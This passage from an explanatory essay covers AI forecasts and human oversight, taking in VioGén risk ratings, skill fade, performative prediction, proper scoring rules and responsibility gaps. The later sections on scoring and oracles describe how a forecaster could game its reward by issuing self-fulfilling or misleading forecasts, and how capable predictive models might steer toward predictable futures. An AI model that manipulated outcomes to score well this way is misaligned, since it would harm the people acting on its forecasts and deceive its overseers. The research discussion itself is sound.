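In the last row, accepting the forecast protects her even when she is 99% sure it is wrong. The penalty could be a reprimand, but extra work has a similar effect and usually falls on the person who disagrees.

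VioGén made it easier for police officers to accept its risk rating than to change it. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book about the system, describes how the software showed the automatic rating and asked whether the officer agreed. An officer who disagreed had to choose another level and give reasons. Officers accepted about 95% of the ratings, according to research published in 2014 that the book cites. Officials gave the New York Times the same figure ten years later. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, concludes that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm.

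The 95% figure can't establish that by itself, because officers may accept ratings after considering them and agreeing. The ratings do contain information about risk. In official reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them, VioGén had rated 55 (56%) as negligible or low risk, compared with about 83% of all active cases in 2024. These figures suggest that women with higher ratings were killed at nearly four times the rate of the others, even though they got more protection. The comparison is rough because the reports cover 2010 to 2022, and the ministry points out that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment.

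Of the women rated low risk, 14% later reported further harm, so officers still had mistakes to catch, but their incentives to catch them were weak. An officer who raised a rating had to justify it and find the patrols that day, whereas accepting a low rating almost never led to a death that anyone would investigate. The ministry says that about 0.03% of reported victims have been killed after an assessment. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, told the New York Times that when such a system fails, people treat the failure as a human monitoring error. That raises the penalty for accepting a wrong rating, but only after a rare and public disaster. A police force could make the penalties for accepting and raising a rating more equal by asking officers for a short reason in either case, and by reviewing a random sample of accepted ratings as well as changed ones.

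### How skill fades

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from factories and aircraft, why people who supervise machines gradually get worse at it. Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, so operators get the hardest parts. They must take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation, but they have had little practice because the machine normally does the job. They also have to watch for faults that hardly ever occur, and people can't keep that up for much more than half an hour.

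Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant can be misleadingly good at it, because they learned the job by hand, which their successors won't have done. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

A study from Poland suggests that doctors can lose skill within months. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors used it for some patients and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer:

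| Examinations | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study was observational, so other things could have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 and said the heavier workload might explain the result.

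The last row of the table supports that doubt. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had alone a few months earlier, although such software usually raises detection in trials. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were examining everyone less carefully. The software could have made them less careful. In a 2022 eye-tracking experiment, Joel Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when software was marking polyps for them. To settle the question, researchers could randomly assign doctors to several months with or without AI, then test all of them without it.

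Forecasters may lose something similar when they hand over their work. Harford compares asking an AI for a forecast with asking one to write an essay, because however good the result, the person who asked hasn't done the thinking. A scenario exercise makes experts and decision makers work through possible futures together. Harford also cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. Staff at a ministry that buys its forecasts miss the practice that would help them recognise a bad one.

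In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one. They recommend training people to recognise their own fatigue, rotating them between tasks and arranging work so that they keep their expertise. Having people practise on real cases can lower accuracy. If a model is right in 80% of cases and a person in 70%, having the person decide a tenth of the cases alone lowers overall accuracy by one percentage point. An organisation can avoid most of that loss by asking the person for a forecast before showing them the model's, though this takes more time.

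### What remains if the system goes

Overruling a single forecast is easier than doing without the system. A hospital that withdraws a trained score such as eCART can return to the NEWS chart the same day if its nurses still take the readings and know how to use them. The hospital can test whether it is able to make this switch by turning the score off for a planned shift.

The Pentagon had more trouble when it fell out with Anthropic, whose language model Claude was part of Maven. Newsmax reported in April 2026 that the company had demanded that the military not use Claude for fully automated strikes or for tracking US citizens, and that Google, xAI and OpenAI were possible replacements. According to Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*, Claude was to stay in Maven until the military found a substitute, although the government had already dropped Anthropic from a defence contract.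 The same article describes exercises in which 20 soldiers using Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war. If Maven failed, 20 soldiers would be too few to do that work by hand, even if they all knew how.

Most learned weather models depend on physics-based ones. They train on reanalyses, which researchers produce by running a physics-based model over past decades and correcting it with observations. Most also start each day's forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere that a weather service makes in a similar way. If a service shut down its physics-based model to save money, it would lose its fallback, and its learned models would need another source of starting conditions and new training data. Forecasters would also have no physics-based forecast to compare with the learned models in record-breaking heat, where the main European physics-based model has done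 better.

This dependence may weaken. In 2024 Mihai Alexe and colleagues at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts described GraphDOP, a model that learns directly from observations and starts its forecasts directly from them. Even if such models become good enough to replace the others, a service that wanted to keep the physics-based model as a backup would still need people who can run and repair it.

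### Whether required oversight does harm

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring a person to supervise an algorithm can make matters worse. Green compared 41 policies that called for human oversight with the evidence on how people use algorithms, and found that people mostly couldn't do what the policies required. The requirement still reassured the public, so a government could adopt a flawed system that might otherwise have met more resistance. It also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would review that case before the agency could go ahead.

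Later work has accepted much of this criticism and tried to improve oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people have responsibility but no power to prevent harm. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also divide the work, so that one person checks individual outputs while others look for patterns across many cases or enforce the rules. An officer with one woman's file can't tell whether VioGén's ratings are too low overall. In October 2026, the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review because only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme rating (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*).

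An employer can test the people who check individual outputs by planting forecasts it knows are wrong, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. The test has to be fairly large to measure their detection rate precisely. If a doctor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If she caught 60 of 100, it would run from about 50% to 69%. The employer also has to count how many correct forecasts she rejects, because otherwise she could pass by rejecting everything.

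Faas and colleagues studied the work of overseeing an AI. They gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred strategies such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline marks. The researchers used these sessions and theory about what makes work motivating to draw up twelve recommendations for the interface overseers use to monitor an AI and step in. But they didn't measure whether following the recommendations leads people to catch more errors.

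Green's proposal and these replies both require evidence that oversight works. They differ when overseers fail the test even though their job is well designed. Green's rule would then keep the agency from relying on them to justify the system, but the agency also has to ask what it would use instead. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who works on VioGén, says that before the system existed, investigations depended on the experience of the individual police officer. According to government figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, though other protections for women also changed in those years. If officers turned out to add nothing to the ratings, Spain could still have grounds to keep VioGén, but it would have to defend the formula on its results and stop citing the officers as a safeguard.

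## Forecasts that change what they predict

When Spain's VioGén system rates a woman as at high risk from her former partner, the police guard her more closely. If that keeps him away, the forecast looks like a false alarm. Many forecasts are about people, who respond to them, whereas a hurricane follows the same path whatever the Hurricane Center predicts.

People's response to a forecast can also make it come true. A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the outcome it forecasts because people act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks an applicant may default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The idea is much older than machine learning. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, using a run on a bank as his example. *Unbiased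 Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) recounts how economists then debated whether a public forecast of social events could ever be correct. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that it could if the forecaster allowed for people's reaction.

### How retraining settles on a self-confirming forecast

Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors withdraw money faster than the bank can pay. A higher forecast frightens more depositors, so the true probability q depends on p:

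q = 0.3 + 0.6p

If the newspaper publishes nothing, the risk is 0.3. But if it publishes 0.3, the risk rises to 0.48 and the forecast is wrong. The only forecast that stays right after people read it is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, where the published forecast p equals the resulting risk q.

The newspaper could arrive at 0.75 without looking for it. Suppose it covers many such banks with a trained model, and retrains the model each year on what happened after the previous year's forecasts:

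| Year | Published forecast | True risk after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The model's errors fell every year, but over the same period its forecasts raised the risk of a run from 0.3 to 0.75. An engineer who watched only the errors would miss this increase.

Perdomo and colleagues describe this with two definitions. Let θ be a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on that model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss on the outcomes it brings about itself:

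θ_optimal = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the outcomes that the stable model brings about:

θ_stable = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_stable)

Changing the model's parameters, θ, changes both the forecasts and the world in the formula for the optimal model, but only the forecasts in the formula for the stable model. Retraining also holds the world fixed, since it fits a new model to outcomes that have already happened. If it reaches a stable model, further retraining returns the same one.

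Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and people don't react too strongly to the forecasts. For squared error, the outcome has to move by less than the forecast does, and in the bank example it moves 0.6 times as much. Retraining can fail when people react more strongly. Suppose a central bank rescues every bank with a forecast of 0.5 or more, and every other bank suffers a run. If the model forecasts 0.3 for every bank, they all suffer runs, and retraining raises the forecast to 1. The central bank then rescues every bank, which prevents the runs, so retraining lowers the forecast to 0 and the cycle repeats.

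*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) points out that a stable model can also be far from optimal. "Optimal" here refers only to forecasting error, and neither the formula for stability nor the one for optimality includes a term for depositors' savings.

### A harmful medical model can look accurate

Doctors sometimes reserve a burdensome treatment for patients they expect to do well. For example, some use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a policy can harm patients while the model still looks accurate.

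Their hypothetical example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It trains a model to forecast six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only patients with a good forecast. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding treatment from the patients it helps most. With made-up figures for 100 patients of each kind, the result might look like this:

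| Tumour | Forecast survival | Survivors when everyone was treated | Survivors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing (still treated) | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing (no longer treated) | 50% | 50 | 30 |

Twenty more patients die within six months. The model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients, rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because patients forecast to do poorly now die more often.

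Checking calibration would reveal a change, since only 30% of patients given a 50% chance of survival survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction can't have improved treatment, because either doctors treated everyone as before or the changes they made didn't affect survival. But if the hospital responds to poor calibration by retraining, the new model will forecast 30% survival for fast-growing tumours. This forecast is correct under the new policy and gives doctors an even stronger reason to withhold radiotherapy.

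A helpful model can look worse after its introduction. If doctors start treating patients with high scores and save them, many of those scores will look like mistakes. A hospital could then withdraw a model that was working. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest considering this when interpreting results like the low AUROC of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan. But the later finding that this model barely beat chance before doctors suspected sepsis suggests that it was simply weak.

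Their proofs cover a simple case, in which patients differ by one yes/no fact and the hospital previously treated either all of them or none. They ran simulations but used no patient data, so the work shows that the problem can occur under ordinary conditions but not how often it does. They recommend randomly choosing which doctors or other caregivers get the model, then comparing patient outcomes between the two groups. The child protection trial by Grimon and Mills followed the same principle by counting children's injuries instead of correct scores.

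### Selective labels

Retraining can't correct a forecast if the decision based on it prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017 ("label" is the machine learning term for a recorded outcome). A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. Suppose its model forecasts a 30% default rate for people with no credit history, when the true rate is 10%, and the lender refuses anyone whose forecast is above 20%. It will never lend to these people, so it will never collect the data that would show the forecast is wrong. The model could still be perfectly calibrated on everyone who gets a loan.

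The most troubling cases involve death. Doctors may forecast that a patient in a coma after cardiac arrest will not recover, and so withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and the forecast is recorded as correct. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, observe that a true prediction is hard to fault, and argue that automation worsens the problems of self-fulfilling prophecies.

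A patient's recorded outcome may reflect extra care. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that trusted the model might have sent them home. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* uses pneumonia as an example of how a forecast of low risk that seems accurate can become wrong when hospitals act on it.

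The same thing would happen in the bank example if a regulator took over every bank with a forecast above 0.5. Nobody would find out how many of those banks would have suffered a run.

Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes when some decision makers are more lenient than others, as Angelova's team did with bail judges. A lender can also approve a few applicants at random from those it would normally refuse. Out of 50 such applicants, about 15 should default if the 30% forecast is right, and about five if the true rate is 10%. The lender loses money on the bad loans. Police could hardly check VioGén's ratings this way, because they would have to leave randomly chosen high-risk women without protection.

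### Why honesty can score worse

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts on the assumption that they don't affect the event. In the bank example they do, so q changes with p. Putting q = 0.3 + 0.6p into the formula for the expected score gives:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.3 − 0.2p²

Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best by making p as large as possible. The expected score has two parts: the squared gap between the forecast and the true risk, and the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true risk:

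| Published forecast (p) | True risk (q) | Squared gap (p − q)² | Remaining uncertainty q(1 − q) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.2100 | 0.3000 |
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.0324 | 0.2496 | 0.2820 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.0036 | 0.1344 | 0.1380 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |

Publishing a forecast of 1 overstates the risk of a bank run by ten percentage points, which adds 0.01 to the forecaster's expected Brier penalty. But it also makes a run so likely that little uncertainty is left, which lowers the penalty by almost 0.10 compared with the honest forecast of 0.75. An editor who paid the forecaster by Brier score would therefore be rewarding a forecast that makes a bank run more likely.

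Scoring gives forecasters an incentive to make events more predictable, whether that is good or bad for people. Suppose the risk at a safer bank is q = 0.1 + 0.6p, where p is the published forecast. The honest forecast is 0.25, but the best-scoring one is 0. Publishing 0 would be slightly dishonest, since the true risk would be 10%, but it would calm depositors.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that this can happen under every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. For each rule, there are situations in which exactly one forecast would be honest but another scores better. They also showed that, if people's reactions vary reasonably smoothly with the forecast, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest unless it assigns some outcome a probability of zero.

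For yes/no questions, a different scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as the designer likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people react to the forecast. But the rule might penalize errors near one probability thousands of times more than errors near another, so a model trained this way could be very inaccurate where the penalties are small. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty in every case. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast under a version of the Brier score was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

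### Whether training produces such a forecaster

These proofs apply to a forecaster that chooses the forecast that will score best. Whether training produces such a forecaster depends on the method. Retraining the bank model moves its forecasts towards recorded outcomes, which leads to a forecast of 0.75. Reinforcement learning could instead have the model try different forecasts on live banks and reinforce those that scored well, which would push its forecasts towards 1.

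Oesterheld and colleagues examined several methods that treat outcomes as given, including retraining, and found that they lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts without favouring one honest forecast over another. Their bank-run example has a more complicated formula, under which forecasts of a 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 probability of a run would each be accurate. With repeated retraining, a model that starts below 0.6 settles at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 settles at 0.9. The model's starting point therefore determines whether the bank is fairly safe or a run is nearly certain, without anyone choosing between them.

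The AI researcher Abram Demski dramatised this dispute in his story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (listed under October 2019 in LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*). A company has built a machine that predicts almost anything. An intern worries that several predictions might each come true if announced, so the machine must somehow choose among them. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its predictions to look more like past observations, so it might keep changing its prediction without ever settling on one. Demski leaves the dispute unresolved.

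In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider the risks of a very capable language model that works by predicting the world. Suppose investors ask it for a share price a year ahead and trade on the answer. If the model takes their reaction into account, it could predict a fall, and that prediction could cause a sell-off that makes it true. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model seeking accuracy would favour stable, easily predicted futures, and note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the same incentive for any AI system that only answers questions and is judged on its accuracy.

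This is conjecture about future systems, supported by the mathematics of the incentive but not by observations of a deployed forecaster. Hubinger and colleagues do not assume that models will generally try to maximise accuracy. Developers can avoid the incentive during training by using questions whose outcomes are already settled, because no forecast can change those outcomes. The incentive could return if a company repeatedly released several versions and kept the ones that scored best on live questions.

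### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the incentive. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions. Theirs is a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer. Occasionally, at random, software hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever happens:

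reward = I × S(outcome, forecast)

I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. Influencing readers can't raise the reward, so the oracle does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams (2019)* makes the same point with a causal diagram in which no path leads from the actual world to the oracle's reward.

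Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the network publicly forecast 6. During training, the error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. The network had no ability to plan or manipulate anyone, so the result doesn't show that the method would restrain a system that could.

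In the bank example, a counterfactual oracle would publish a risk of 0.3, and the actual risk would then be 0.48. Such an error can be welcome when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn into "self-negating prophecies". But the same error would mislead a depositor who wants to know whether her money is safe.

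The method also requires many questions. If software hid 1% of the answers, a tester who needed 784 scored forecasts, as in the earlier example of comparing two forecasters, would have to ask 78,400 questions. Nobody can ask another oracle a question whose answer is hidden, because the first oracle might then forecast the effect of the second one's answer. This condition is hard to meet when several companies sell forecasts on the same events.

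Hubinger and colleagues considered asking a model to predict a world in which people ignore its predictions, but were generally pessimistic about this approach. Other AI systems might still work out what the model would have predicted and act on that. The model might also assign such a low probability to people ignoring a powerful predictor that it would infer an unusual explanation, such as a deceptive AI having already taken over. The researchers preferred to ask about worlds without any powerful AI.

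Heitzig objects to the counterfactual question because its answer describes a world where nobody reads the forecast, which is the wrong world once someone does. He also objects to letting a system choose among several self-consistent answers, because it could learn to use that choice to steer events. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities by a fixed rule that leaves it nothing to choose. Under a mild assumption, the set for a simple question runs from the risk if nobody hears a forecast to the level that repeated forecasting would reach. For the bank, that range is 0.3 to 0.75. Heitzig proved that such an answer always exists, but nobody knows how depositors would react to such a wide range.

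### Scoring advice about what to do

When people use forecasts for advice, they can check only the forecast for the option they choose, as with other conditional forecasts. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper scoring rule does not reward honesty in this situation.

Suppose a regulator can give a shaky bank an emergency loan or wait. The true chance of a run is 40% with the loan and 90% without it. A forecaster estimates both, and the regulator chooses the option with the lower forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the regulator makes the loan and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.24. But the forecaster could falsely claim that the chance of a run with the loan is 95%. The regulator would then wait, so nobody could check the false forecast, and the accurate 90% forecast for waiting would earn a better (lower) expected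 score of 0.09.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that a broad class of scoring rules can't ensure honest forecasts when the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Yiling Chen and colleagues showed that decision scoring rules, which take the choice of action into account, make honest forecasts possible if the decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen.

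The regulator could follow the advice nine times out of ten, choose the other option the rest of the time, and divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the option chosen. On average, the forecaster's score is then the sum of its scores on both options, whichever one it recommends:

0.9 × (score on recommended option / 0.9) + 0.1 × (score on other option / 0.1)

An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, and the lie about the loan would raise that to 0.63. But the regulator now has to withhold the loan from one bank in ten, which raises the average risk of a run from 40% to 45%. Withholding it from only one bank in a thousand would reduce the harm, but any score for a bank denied the loan would then be multiplied by a thousand.

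Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed letting the forecaster choose the action and rewarding it for how good the result is. The forecaster in the example would then recommend the loan. However, Hubinger and colleagues warn that rewarding a system for producing desirable outcomes turns it from a predictor into an agent that pursues goals. Rewarding good results would also require someone to define them correctly.

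*Joint Scoring Rules* instead proposes making two forecasters compete, rewarding each for how much better it scores than the other. If one forecaster persuades the regulator to wait, the outcome becomes easier to predict for both, so neither gains an advantage. This removes the incentive to steer the decision without requiring the regulator to take a bad option at random. The argument depends on the forecasters competing, but two copies of one model might make the same mistakes.

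Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested another method for choosing research projects. The funder pays for both the project the oracle recommends and a random one, then rewards the oracle for how much better its choice does. This wouldn't work for a regulator with a single bank, who can't try both options. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists other remedies, including scoring forecasts on outcomes that people can observe before they make the decision. Researchers could also use the *Freeciv* experiments that Alexander describes to test advisers, because they can score the options a player didn't choose.

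### Trading, influence and power

AI forecasts already influence some financial decisions. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, says that some of the company's customers use its forecasts when trading, and he thinks AI forecasting is probably already having a small effect on markets. Mantic has also worked for the British government. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, says hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers and expects AI forecasters to dominate prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket soon. Both founders sell forecasts, so their expectations may be optimistic, but Shevlane's account of customers trading on the forecasts describes current use.

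Trading on a forecast doesn't always change the event it predicts. A bet on whether a song will top the charts has little effect on how many people listen to it, but selling shares because their price is forecast to fall pushes the price down. Investors can cause a fall that none of them wants, because anyone who hears the forecast does better by selling before the others.

The incentive to misreport depends on how strongly people react. If q = 0.3 + s × p, where s measures the forecast's influence, the results are:

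| Influence (s) | Self-consistent forecast | Best-scoring forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 |

When s is 0.1, the best dishonest forecast improves the expected Brier score by only about 0.0003, which would be hard to notice and hardly worth pursuing, but when s is 0.5, the improvement is 0.04. A forecaster with few customers may therefore have little reason to misreport, but that could change as more people act on its forecasts, even if the system stays the same.

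The philosopher Carissa Véliz, author of *Prophecy*, argues that prediction can be a way to exert power. Harford quotes her as saying that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there, and he connects this to the powerful companies that control AI forecasting systems. People can use a forecast to justify a decision that helps make it come true, so the argument applies even if the AI has no goals of its own.

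Véliz's argument is strongest where the forecaster, or whoever acts on the forecast, has power over the outcome. Nobody can steer a hurricane to match its forecast, but a lender that expects a borrower to default can charge her more. An employer that expects an applicant to fail can refuse to hire him. If the borrower then defaults, the lender will record a correct forecast, and she cannot easily prove that she could have repaid at the ordinary rate.

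## Who is responsible for a decision based on a forecast

If a lender raises a borrower's interest rate because of a forecast, and the higher rate causes her to default, she can at least blame the lender for charging her more. Responsibility is harder to assign when a forecast is wrong, someone is harmed, and everyone involved seems to have acted reasonably.

We usually blame people for a harm only if they had control over what they did and knew the relevant facts, or should have known them. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle, we blame the pharmacist, because the nurse controlled what they did but didn't know the label was wrong.

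### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine can learn, there may be nobody who meets these conditions. The manufacturer of an ordinary product specifies how it will behave, and a buyer who uses it as intended accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the candle's owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.

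Nobody can fully specify in advance how a machine will behave if its behaviour depends on what it learns. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. A responsibility gap is a harm like this one, for which nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible.

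Suppose a hospital buys a model that scores patients' risk of deteriorating and gives a warning for 90% of those who do. One evening a patient's score is very low, so a doctor with several sicker-looking patients leaves her until morning, and she dies overnight. The model turns out to give low scores to patients with her rare combination of readings. The developer and the hospital had both tested it properly, but too few of their test patients had that combination to reveal the fault. The doctor controlled his own decision, but neither he, the developer nor the hospital knew the score was wrong.

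This case is less extreme than Matthias's examples in two ways. His argument relies heavily on machines that keep learning during use. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) points out that developers fix the parameters of nearly all such systems before release. A hospital can therefore test the same model it will use, although it still has to assume that future patients will resemble the test patients. Matthias also discussed a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no specialist to check its results, whereas our patient had a doctor nearby.

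The hospital also knew roughly how many deteriorating patients its score would miss. If 500 patients deteriorate each year and the score catches 90% of them, it will miss about 50. Matthias dismissed this kind of knowledge because a statistic can't prevent a particular error. But a railway that knows one of its worn signals will fail each year can't excuse a crash by saying it didn't know which one. Whether the hospital has an excuse depends on what else it could have done. It can defend its choice to the family if the NEWS chart would have missed 80 patients, but if the chart would have missed only 30, the hospital is at fault for choosing the trained score, even though it couldn't have predicted this death.

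### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) asked what people need in order to stay responsible for a machine whose individual actions they don't direct. Campaigners and governments had been calling for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without explaining in detail what it meant. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

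Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them, so it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies failed to do this. It was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The doctor uses the score to find patients who are getting worse. It failed to do this on the night the patient died, but a system can track the doctor's reason without being right every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to decide how reliable is enough, and a hospital might reasonably settle on 90%. A model that mainly detected doctors' suspicions would be more like the snow detector. Epic's original sepsis model had some of this fault because its inputs included antibiotic orders.

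The hospital also has to decide whose reasons count. Its managers might set a high cut-off to spare the critical care team unnecessary calls, while the ward doctor wants a warning about every patient in danger. The score could then track the managers' reasons well but the doctor's badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave the question of whose reasons should count to further moral argument, and they accept that people can have meaningful control over a system and still use it for bad ends.

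Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver who can no longer control the car is responsible because of his earlier choice to drink.

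In their military example of a failure, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The hospital could have the same problem:

| Person | Understands the score's limits | Accepts responsibility for its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's engineer | Yes | No, she thinks the doctor decides |
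| Ward doctor | No, he thinks a low score rules out danger | Yes |
| Manager who bought the score | No, she relied on the sales presentation | No, she thinks the developer vouched for it |

Every part of the required understanding exists somewhere, but no one person has all of it. The hospital could fix this by teaching the doctor that the score misses one deteriorating patient in ten, or by putting a senior doctor in charge of testing it. Neither fix requires examining the model's internal workings, because tracing requires someone to understand the system's abilities and limits, which is much easier than explaining every score.

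Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people who use a system should check whether it lets them do their duty, and that designers shouldn't make this check unduly difficult. A developer would make it unduly difficult by refusing to let hospitals test its score. Even if the hospital had met both conditions, the patient might still have died, but someone would have understood the risk beforehand and accepted responsibility for it.

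### When blame falls on the nearest person

A hospital may still blame someone when nobody there meets the tracing condition. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. The term alludes to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology's reputation.

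One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and then a relief valve stuck open. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

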